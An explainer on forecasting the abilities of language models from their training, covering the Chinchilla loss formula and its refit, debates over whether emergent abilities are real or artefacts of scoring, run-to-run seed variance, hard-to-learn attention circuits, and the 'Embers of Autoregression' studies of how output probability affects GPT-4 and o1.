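# Predicting emergent capabilities of AI models from the combined effects of their training

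## What is being predicted, and from what

Predicting emergent capabilities means working out what a trained AI model will be able to do, and how it will tend to behave, before anyone tests it. Researchers reason from what shaped the model: its training objective, its data, the preferences of the optimisation algorithm, its scale, and any rewards its developers added afterwards. Prediction is needed because programmers choose the network's structure and learning algorithm but don't write the model's abilities by hand. Those abilities are "discovered, not designed", a phrase that CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes in an explainer on emergence. Most of the predictions that have held up so far concern small models and synthetic tasks, so how far to trust a result depends a good deal on the size of the models behind it.

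### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first. The training program runs the model on real text, checks the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

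Training lowers the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token. Surprise is measured in nats and defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero if that probability was one, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

The optimiser is the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes, and the choice of optimiser can affect the resulting model even when the objective and the data stay the same. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two common optimisers, Adam and AdamW, on models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and AdamW produced better models. AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter therefore stays large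 only if a large value lowers the loss enough to offset the pull. Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and is roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

All of this describes pretraining on broad text. Developers usually follow it with mid-training on selected data, then post-training on demonstrations of the behaviour they want or on rewards. In reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the optimiser makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a forecast based only on pretraining leaves out more and more of what shapes a current system.

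The stages also interact. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe with 100 billion tokens of mid-training on very long inputs. That stage alone gave the model some of the long-input ability that normally comes from the dedicated long-context stage after it. A model that went through both stages beat the usual long-context model on a long-input benchmark at every length from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. The recipe also required a choice about the training objective, because the mid-training data mixed records of an AI agent's actions with the replies of the tools it called. If the replies count towards the loss, the model has to learn how its environment reacts, but they are often long and noisy, and predicting them may use up capacity needed to predict the agent's own actions.

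### The loss formula

Average loss is the easiest thing to forecast about a language model. The usual formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to finished training runs. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which more parameters or data cannot remove because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. The term with N is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. The term with D is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. Each term shrinks as a power of its variable. Theory for simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half, but the fitted exponents are lower, so extra parameters and tokens reduce the loss more slowly than that theory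 suggests.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. Hoffmann's team predicted that, with the compute DeepMind had used to train the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, a model a quarter of the size trained on four times the data would do better. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model they had used to make the prediction.

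The published constants were nevertheless wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures by reading the colour of each dot, and refitted the formula:

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

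The original fitting procedure stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. Printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 added a rounding error that distorts the data term by about 13 per cent at typical sizes. The faulty constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla actually had. The main forecast still held because two other estimation methods in the same paper had independently supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio of 20 also holds under three different interpretations of the models' parameter counts. Researchers still fit the same five constants, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

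The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 nats for Gopher (1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13), which was trained on 300 billion tokens, and about 1.97 for Chinchilla (1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08). Chinchilla's smaller size adds slightly to its predicted loss, but its additional training data reduces the loss by more.

### Why the loss does not name the abilities

That is a difference of less than 0.03 nats. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60 per cent and Chinchilla 67.5 per cent. The formula has no term for performance on exam questions, arithmetic or any other task, and it gives no way to convert a difference in nats into a difference in benchmark scores.

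*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains how a model's average performance can change smoothly while its performance on a particular task changes abruptly. Any one task is a "tiny slice" of the model's output distribution, so a rapid change in it can have little effect on the average. Similarly, the weather on a given day is harder to forecast than the average for the season. The paper's example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion model 8 per cent, and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) remarks that the emergence of arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve.

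Loss still helps predict abilities if the training data stay fixed. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), two models that reach a similar training loss on the same data will score similarly on later tests, even if other parts of their training differed. The relation between loss and scores changes when the data change. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models trained on two web-text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, both collections gave the same curve of score against loss when loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code instead, C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked better.

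A curve also cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user happens to supply the right input.

### Two senses of "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) counts an ability as emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This is the most widely used definition, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). As CSET observes, the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the 2022 paper relies on both. In that paper's graphs, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. Researchers still dispute whether such jumps are a property of the models or a result of how the tests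 are scored. The survey also reports a stricter requirement from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that a claim of emergence should identify a mechanism inside the network as well as a jump on a benchmark.

The threshold for an ability can differ between models. On one arithmetic benchmark, Wei and colleagues report that performance jumps at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. A prediction that addition appears at a certain number of parameters is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the data and the rest of the training.

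This definition compares separate, finished models of different sizes. Researchers also call an ability emergent when it appears abruptly during the training of one model. The clearest case in language models involves in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly and measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They traced the improvement to a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Transformers, the standard design for language models, contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In this circuit, an attention head called an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared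 in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

In a standard transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. One records at each position which token came just before it. The other, the induction head itself, finds a position where the recorded token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at that position. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

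These heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the model's advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The window and the final level are much the same across model sizes, except that one-layer models never reach that level. By Wei and colleagues' definition, then, this ability is hardly emergent among models with at least two layers, although it appears very suddenly within a run. The evidence on three-digit addition in GPT-3, by contrast, comes from comparing finished models, so it doesn't show when in a run the skill appeared.

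Predictions can also target when something emerges during a training run. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task. They found that only three directions in parameter space account for the emergence of an induction head, and that the time until it forms grows with the square of the input length.

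### The form of a composed prediction

A forecast about an ability normally has to combine several influences. Here, "training pressure" means anything in training that makes some behaviours more likely to be learned than others, and a "composed prediction" is a forecast that combines two or more pressures. Neither term is established; researchers write of objectives, data distributions, inductive biases and selection pressures. A complete composed prediction includes a list of the pressures, what each one favours, the rule for combining them, and an observation that would refute the prediction, which is the part most often missing.

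An experiment by Olsson and colleagues comes close to the full form, with a limit of architecture as one of its ingredients. Next-token prediction on text full of repetition favours any mechanism that copies from earlier in the passage. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot express an induction head, because the mechanism needs one head to build on another. If the ability appears only where the objective favours the mechanism and the architecture permits it, then lifting the restriction should be enough to produce it. So they altered the keys, the vectors by which attention heads find each position, and blended each token's key with that of the token before:

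$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a single head can attend directly to the position whose predecessor matches the current token. The altered one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier than usual. If the one-layer models had not acquired it, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis. The prediction and the result appeared in the same paper, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, and the paper cautions against strong conclusions about large models.

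Later work supported that caution. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning in the narrower sense, as accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so the older account may describe an earlier stage in their development. But extending that account from small models to large ones, or from token loss to task accuracy, would have been misleading.

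Scale alone can also refute an explanation for a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, with one example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later rose above chance without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

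Composed predictions differ most in their combining rule. Where training minimises or maximises a sum of terms, such as a loss plus a penalty or several rewards together, the forecast is the behaviour that does best on the total. For a task with many steps, researchers can multiply the success rates of the steps, so ten steps at 90 per cent each give about 35 per cent for the whole task. Some predictions weigh how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is, so the simpler solution wins until the data justify the more complex one. Others apply the training stages in sequence, with the model from one stage as the starting point of the next. Where there is no theory of the mechanism, researchers fit a curve to small runs and extend it. The loss formula is an example, and it assumes that the shortfalls from size and from data simply add. That assumption has limits, and Besiroglu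 and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, because the losses of those runs were far higher than the formula allows.

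## Why abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have traced sudden jumps in ability to all-or-nothing scoring, random differences between training runs, and circuits that are hard to learn in training. More than one of these causes can affect the same task, but each implies a different forecast.

### All-or-nothing scoring

If a model gets each of a task's m steps right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, it completes the whole task with probability $p^m$. For ten steps:

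| Success per step (p) | Expected wrong steps out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

When only a flawless result earns credit, a model's score goes from near-total failure to frequent success even though the model has only been making fewer and fewer mistakes. Most of the visible gain comes late. Raising p, the success rate on each step, from 0.70 to 0.71 adds less than half a percentage point to the success rate on the whole task, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about nine.

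Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many published jumps arise in this way. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters N. The probability of a correct token is e raised to minus the loss, so for an answer of m tokens:

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{m}$$

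Here c and α are constants, and α is negative so that the loss falls as N grows. The formula changes smoothly, but accuracy on long answers seems to jump on the usual graph, which shows model size on a logarithmic axis. Token edit distance, an alternative score, counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly m(1 − p), which changes gradually.

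The team tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As the models got larger, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by edit distance. The team also predicted that a larger test would reveal some skill in the small models, and every model beat chance on it. Test size matters because a model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. On 100 questions, it will most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability. The team derived its predictions from the formula and then tested them in the same paper, but the jumps in accuracy were already public.

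Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the jumps that others had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target string exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. The team could also create jumps by changing the scoring rule. Small image networks improved smoothly at recognising handwritten digits, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the team gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

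The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the resulting error can be large. If a model gets every step right on nine ten-step tasks out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, its success rate per step is 0.9. The formula predicts that it will complete 35 per cent of the tasks, but it completes 90 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, not that real emergence is impossible.

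The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) replies that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. An athlete's jump height may grow steadily with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Long reasoning is similar, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Where the steps are known, a forecaster should predict the success rate per step, which improves gradually across smaller models, and calculate the whole-task rate from that. The post's more serious point is that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into predictable steps until some system has solved it, so there is no per-step success rate to extrapolate.

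### Thresholds under smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in ability that remained when they changed the metric. They plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained their main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

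On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

To check whether scoring was responsible for the threshold, Du and colleagues looked at a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two exam benchmarks. The threshold was still there. They also computed the Brier score, which Schaeffer's team had used to make jumps disappear in the LaMDA models. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right values (one for the correct option, zero for the others), so lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives A a probability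 of one averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option a quarter averages 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 need not be progress on the task. In Du's models, the Brier score did fall before the threshold, but it didn't go below 0.75 until the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same test to the LaMDA results and conclude that only the largest model did better than chance on the four rescored tasks. This part of their reply is weaker because it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team normalised the scores.

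The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Past the threshold, Du's scores climb gradually, so changing the metric leaves a bend in the curve, not a vertical jump. The bend still makes forecasting hard, because the flat stretch before it gives no trend to extrapolate. For the word problems, Du and colleagues report only whether the final answer was exactly right. Since a solution takes several steps, some of the flat stretch may again be an effect of $p^m$.

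It is less clear why certain tasks have a threshold. The team suspects that the reason is their difficulty. Performance on RACE, a reading test with much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, improves from the start, but its questions are about a passage given to the model, whereas MMLU's draw on specialist knowledge.

If the threshold loss is known, it can be converted into a model size. With the amount of data fixed, the loss formula gives

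$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where η is the threshold, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and α are fitted constants. But Du and colleagues read the value of 2.2 off their curves after training, and it belongs to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Since different sizes follow one curve, a small model trained for long enough could in principle reveal the threshold for a larger one trained on the same data. Models that have not yet reached the threshold give no sign of where it lies.

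### Luck between training runs

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one trained model per size. But the result of a single training run also depends on its random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025; ICML 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated training hundreds of times to see how much the seed matters.

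For one task, addition, they trained small transformers from scratch on examples up to 35 digits long and tested them at 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not, with few in between. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size. Some seeds gave a sudden jump in performance as the models grew and others gave a nearly straight line, even though the data and settings were the same throughout.

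A jump on such a graph can therefore mean that one run happened to land in the lower group and the run at the next size in the upper one. Average accuracy is a mixture:

$$\text{mean accuracy} = q\,\mu_s + (1-q)\,\mu_f$$

where q is the probability that a run succeeds, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_f$ are the average scores of successful and failed runs. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones zero. If a larger model raises q from 0.45 to 0.55, the mean moves from about 40 to 50 per cent. The most common result moves from zero to 90. In the addition experiment, the most common result did jump at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually.

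At smaller sizes, success did begin abruptly. No run succeeded until the network reached a minimum capacity of three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only when the network was well above that minimum, so anyone who trained one model per size would probably have placed the minimum too high.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had caused the two groups. They replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over the test. The runs still split into two groups, so the smoother metrics that Schaeffer's team recommends would not have removed this kind of jump.

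The evidence from language models is less direct, because pretraining a large model 80 times is too expensive. The team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. They expected the results to fall into two groups near the point where the ability appears, as they had with the small transformers.

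With 5 per cent MMLU data, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that score consistently with the 10 per cent mixture. Loss on the MMLU answers also showed the split, but the ordinary training loss formed one smooth cluster, so a forecaster watching only the training loss couldn't have told the two kinds of run apart.

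Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent on four-option questions. The groups differ mostly in whether a model answers in the required form, and only runs that score well above 25 per cent show recovered knowledge. Resetting the top of a finished model is also a milder source of randomness than pretraining from scratch.

A training run can also fail because the model has learned the wrong rule. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, again with 80 seeds per setting. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb it finds produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The example questions in training fitted both rules, while other sentences in the data mostly favoured the correct one. Three-layer models clustered around 70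 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. Added capacity made the models more consistent. Most six-layer models reached 100 per cent, but some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored zero.

Changes in the odds that a training run succeeds can make larger models look worse. On the counting task, widening a four-layer network first lowered average accuracy and then raised it. Among runs that scored at least 50 per cent, accuracy kept rising as the network widened. The dip came entirely from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

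For abilities like these, a forecaster would have to predict both q, the probability that a run succeeds, and the score of a successful run. Estimating q takes many runs. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error of the estimate is about 16 percentage points with 10 seeds and about 6 with 80. The forecaster would have to measure q on small models, extrapolate it to a large one, and apply the result to a single run that will either succeed or fail.

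### Circuits that are hard to find

Zhao's experiments compare finished models and don't show what happens inside a network when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a training run when this happens. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten versions trained with different random seeds.

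The tasks were simple. In one, the model saw a string followed by the same string without its final token, and had to supply that token. In others, it had to continue a numbered list or pick the right name to finish a sentence about two people. The team counted an ability as present once the correct token became the model's most likely output, and looked for the first checkpoint where this happened.

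On the string-copying task, the ten seeds of a given size learned to copy at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned. All ten seeds learned at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly even though the team measured a continuous quantity, the probability of the correct token. That probability stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or roughly 2 billion tokens, so a jump there could have taken up to that long.

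The leap coincided with a change in what certain attention heads attended to. On the copying task, one head had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair that forms an induction circuit. To test whether this change caused the leap, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint that failed and replaced its attention patterns, one head at a time, with those of the first checkpoint that succeeded. They left the rest of the network unchanged. Transferring the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect made up most of the difference in performance between the two checkpoints.

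This is good evidence that attention was the missing piece at that moment. But it covers only the last step before the ability appeared, so it doesn't show that the rest of the network was ready much earlier. The main results also rest on one prompt per task. When copying was tested with several prompts, the ability appeared at different times, and the sets of important heads overlapped only partly, though still about five times as much as random sets would.

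The team built a task with a known answer to find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A model that attends to only two of the three relevant bits can still do no better than chance, because the third can flip the result. Partial progress therefore barely lowers the loss, and the optimiser has little signal to follow until the whole pattern is in place. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. Runs with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

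Patterns that picked out about half of the input bits were the hardest to learn. This may be because there are more of them to choose from, since there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16 but only 560 ways to choose 3. With 32 input bits, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except when an output depended on a single bit or on all of them. With 16 input bits, 8 of them relevant, the models also made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but training finished in under 1,000 when the team nudged the attention scores towards the correct pattern.

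Longer inputs had a similar effect on a second task, in which each cell of a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows made the initial flat stretch longer, although the rule stayed just as simple. Muşat and colleagues likewise found that induction heads take longer to form on longer inputs.

More attention heads helped on both artificial tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately, so having more of them raises the chance that one finds the right pattern. That would explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier. More layers did not help in the same way. A one-layer network reliably solved the bit task, but networks with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps. A forecast based only on the number of parameters would miss this difference between adding heads and adding layers. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how far these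 results apply to harder abilities in models above a billion parameters. Their artificial tasks also involve fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to follow content.

When an ability depends on a hard-to-find circuit, a forecast should estimate when the ability will appear during training. This time varies so much between seeds that the forecast for each model size has to be a range. The probability of success is then the share of seeds for which the ability appears before training ends. Baherwani and colleagues propose that this is why larger models succeed more often in Zhao's experiments.

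This explanation may not account for all the failures Zhao found. A Pythia model without the copying ability might have needed more training, but Zhao's addition models had trained until they fitted their training data, and the failed question-forming models had learned a wrong rule that worked on every question they had seen. More steps on the same data would be unlikely to change such a model, so forecasters have to estimate its chance of learning the ability separately from when the ability would appear.

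## Predictions from the next-word objective

Repeated training runs help forecast whether and when a model will acquire an ability. The training objective can also be used to forecast which tasks a finished model will do badly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived several such forecasts from next-word prediction, the pretraining objective. Their method, which they call teleological, from the Greek word for goal, comes from cognitive science and biology. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference.

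### From the training problem to a prediction

The method starts by describing the task, data and architecture that the model was trained with. A standard language model is a transformer trained to predict the next word of internet text. The researcher then predicts what would be easy or hard for a system that does this well, and tests those predictions on tasks where the most likely text differs from what the user requested.

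A good predictor of text has to track which word sequences are common. This helps it to continue a news story, but it should be irrelevant to reversing a list of words, which has one right answer however odd the result sounds. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would affect accuracy on such tasks anyway. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

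The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the input. The second, the prior, is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. If the input is a coded message, only one answer could have produced it, so every other answer has a true likelihood of zero and the prior should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the likelihood and gives some wrong answers a small nonzero value, which allows the prior to affect the result.

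Suppose a coded sentence decodes to one ending in "a bridge of their owl". From the coded letters alone, the model estimates, imperfectly, that "owl" is 45 times as likely as "own". But "own" is 100 times as probable in that position, so the model will favour "own" by about two to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the network carries it out.

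A model trained to predict the next word should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text. It should also be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, because training on few examples of a task gives it a noisier estimate of the likelihood. The probability of the input should matter less. Networks usually generalize to new inputs within a familiar task, so a rare input should reduce accuracy mainly when the answer depends on that exact input having appeared in training.

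These are predictions that one thing will be harder than another, not that the harder one will be impossible. A better prompt or a larger model that raises both scores doesn't refute them. Equal scores would count against them if both were well above zero and well below 100 per cent.

### The cipher experiment

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The rule is equally simple for all 25 shifts, but people use some of them far more than others. Online forum members hide spoilers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is a natural choice for explaining the cipher.

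McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site as their high-probability text. For a medium set, they used a language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. They then shuffled the words of that set to get a low-probability one, with sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They gave these to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from June 2023, with a prompt that named the shift and showed one example. GPT-4 got these shares of sentences exactly right:

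| What varied | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Output (decoding rot-13) | 51% (news sentences) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Task (decoding news sentences) | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Input (encoding into rot-13) | 21% (news sentences) | 11% (shuffled words) |

The GPT-4 scores are out of date and don't show what current systems can decode. But the predictions were about the differences between conditions, and all three differences were in the predicted direction.

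GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and under 3 per cent on the other 22. Complexity can't explain this gap, since a shift of 2 is no harder to carry out than a shift of 3. The gap is also not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring, since GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text at a shift of 13 and 68.4 at a shift of 10.

Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 go once round the alphabet. But GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences and encoded only 21 per cent. The improbable text is the input when decoding and the output when encoding, so the lower score for encoding fits the prediction that the output's probability matters more than the input's.

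The argument also predicts which mistakes a model will make. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each news sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, then encoded the result. When decoding, both models restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct one. In one case, GPT-4 changed "were chanted" to "were changed". If the model has barely learned a shift, its likelihood estimate is nearly flat, so the prior should determine the answer. At a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered one message with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

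The team also tested ten other tasks. In the C4 web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent when sorting words alphabetically and 32 per cent when sorting them in reverse. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy was more closely related to how often the correct number appears in web text than to how large the number is. Input probability had a large effect when GPT-4 had to recall birthdays from memory. It gave the right date for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least mentioned.

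The frequency estimates are less certain. McCoy and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they used public collections as a stand-in. In one of these, C4, a cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's data may have contained more texts explaining ciphers and fewer forum posts, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. They also published their predictions at the same time as the results.

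*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) expanded the study to include Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Of these, only Llama 3 has a published size, 70 billion parameters. Output probability affected accuracy in nearly every case. One exception was Gemini on ciphers, where it scored zero throughout. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general rule, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13. Two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored zero on most tasks, so their results could not show any pattern. The same is true of a model that gets everything right, because its accuracy does not vary either.

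### What training on reasoning changed

McCoy and colleagues had left later training stages out of their analysis. They assumed that pretraining shapes a model most because it is by far the longest stage. They could test this assumption on OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a chain of thought, or written reasoning before the answer. Rewards for correct reasoning should make a model less dependent on how common a text or task is. But o1 had probably also had a lot of next-word training, which should preserve that dependence.

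In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team repeated part of the study on the September 2024 preview of o1. The effect of output probability remained on all four tasks they used to test it. On ciphers, o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable. GPT-4 had decoded 51 and 13 per cent, so accuracy rose greatly while the gap went from 38 points to 45. With about 100 sentences in each condition, that increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gap narrowed.

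The effect of task frequency shrank for o1. Earlier models had done much worse at forming an acronym from the second letters of words than from the first letters, but o1 scored 99.9 and 100 per cent on the two versions. It also scored about the same on the common and rare versions of four other tasks. Scores near 100 per cent could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder by having o1 sort words that all began with i and decode less probable sentences. On both, o1 did better on the common version.

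o1 also used far more hidden reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was almost equal. The same was true of the rare cipher compared with the common one, but not of the other three pairs of tasks. A rare task can therefore require more computation from a reasoning model without lowering its accuracy, and a test that records only accuracy will not detect this.

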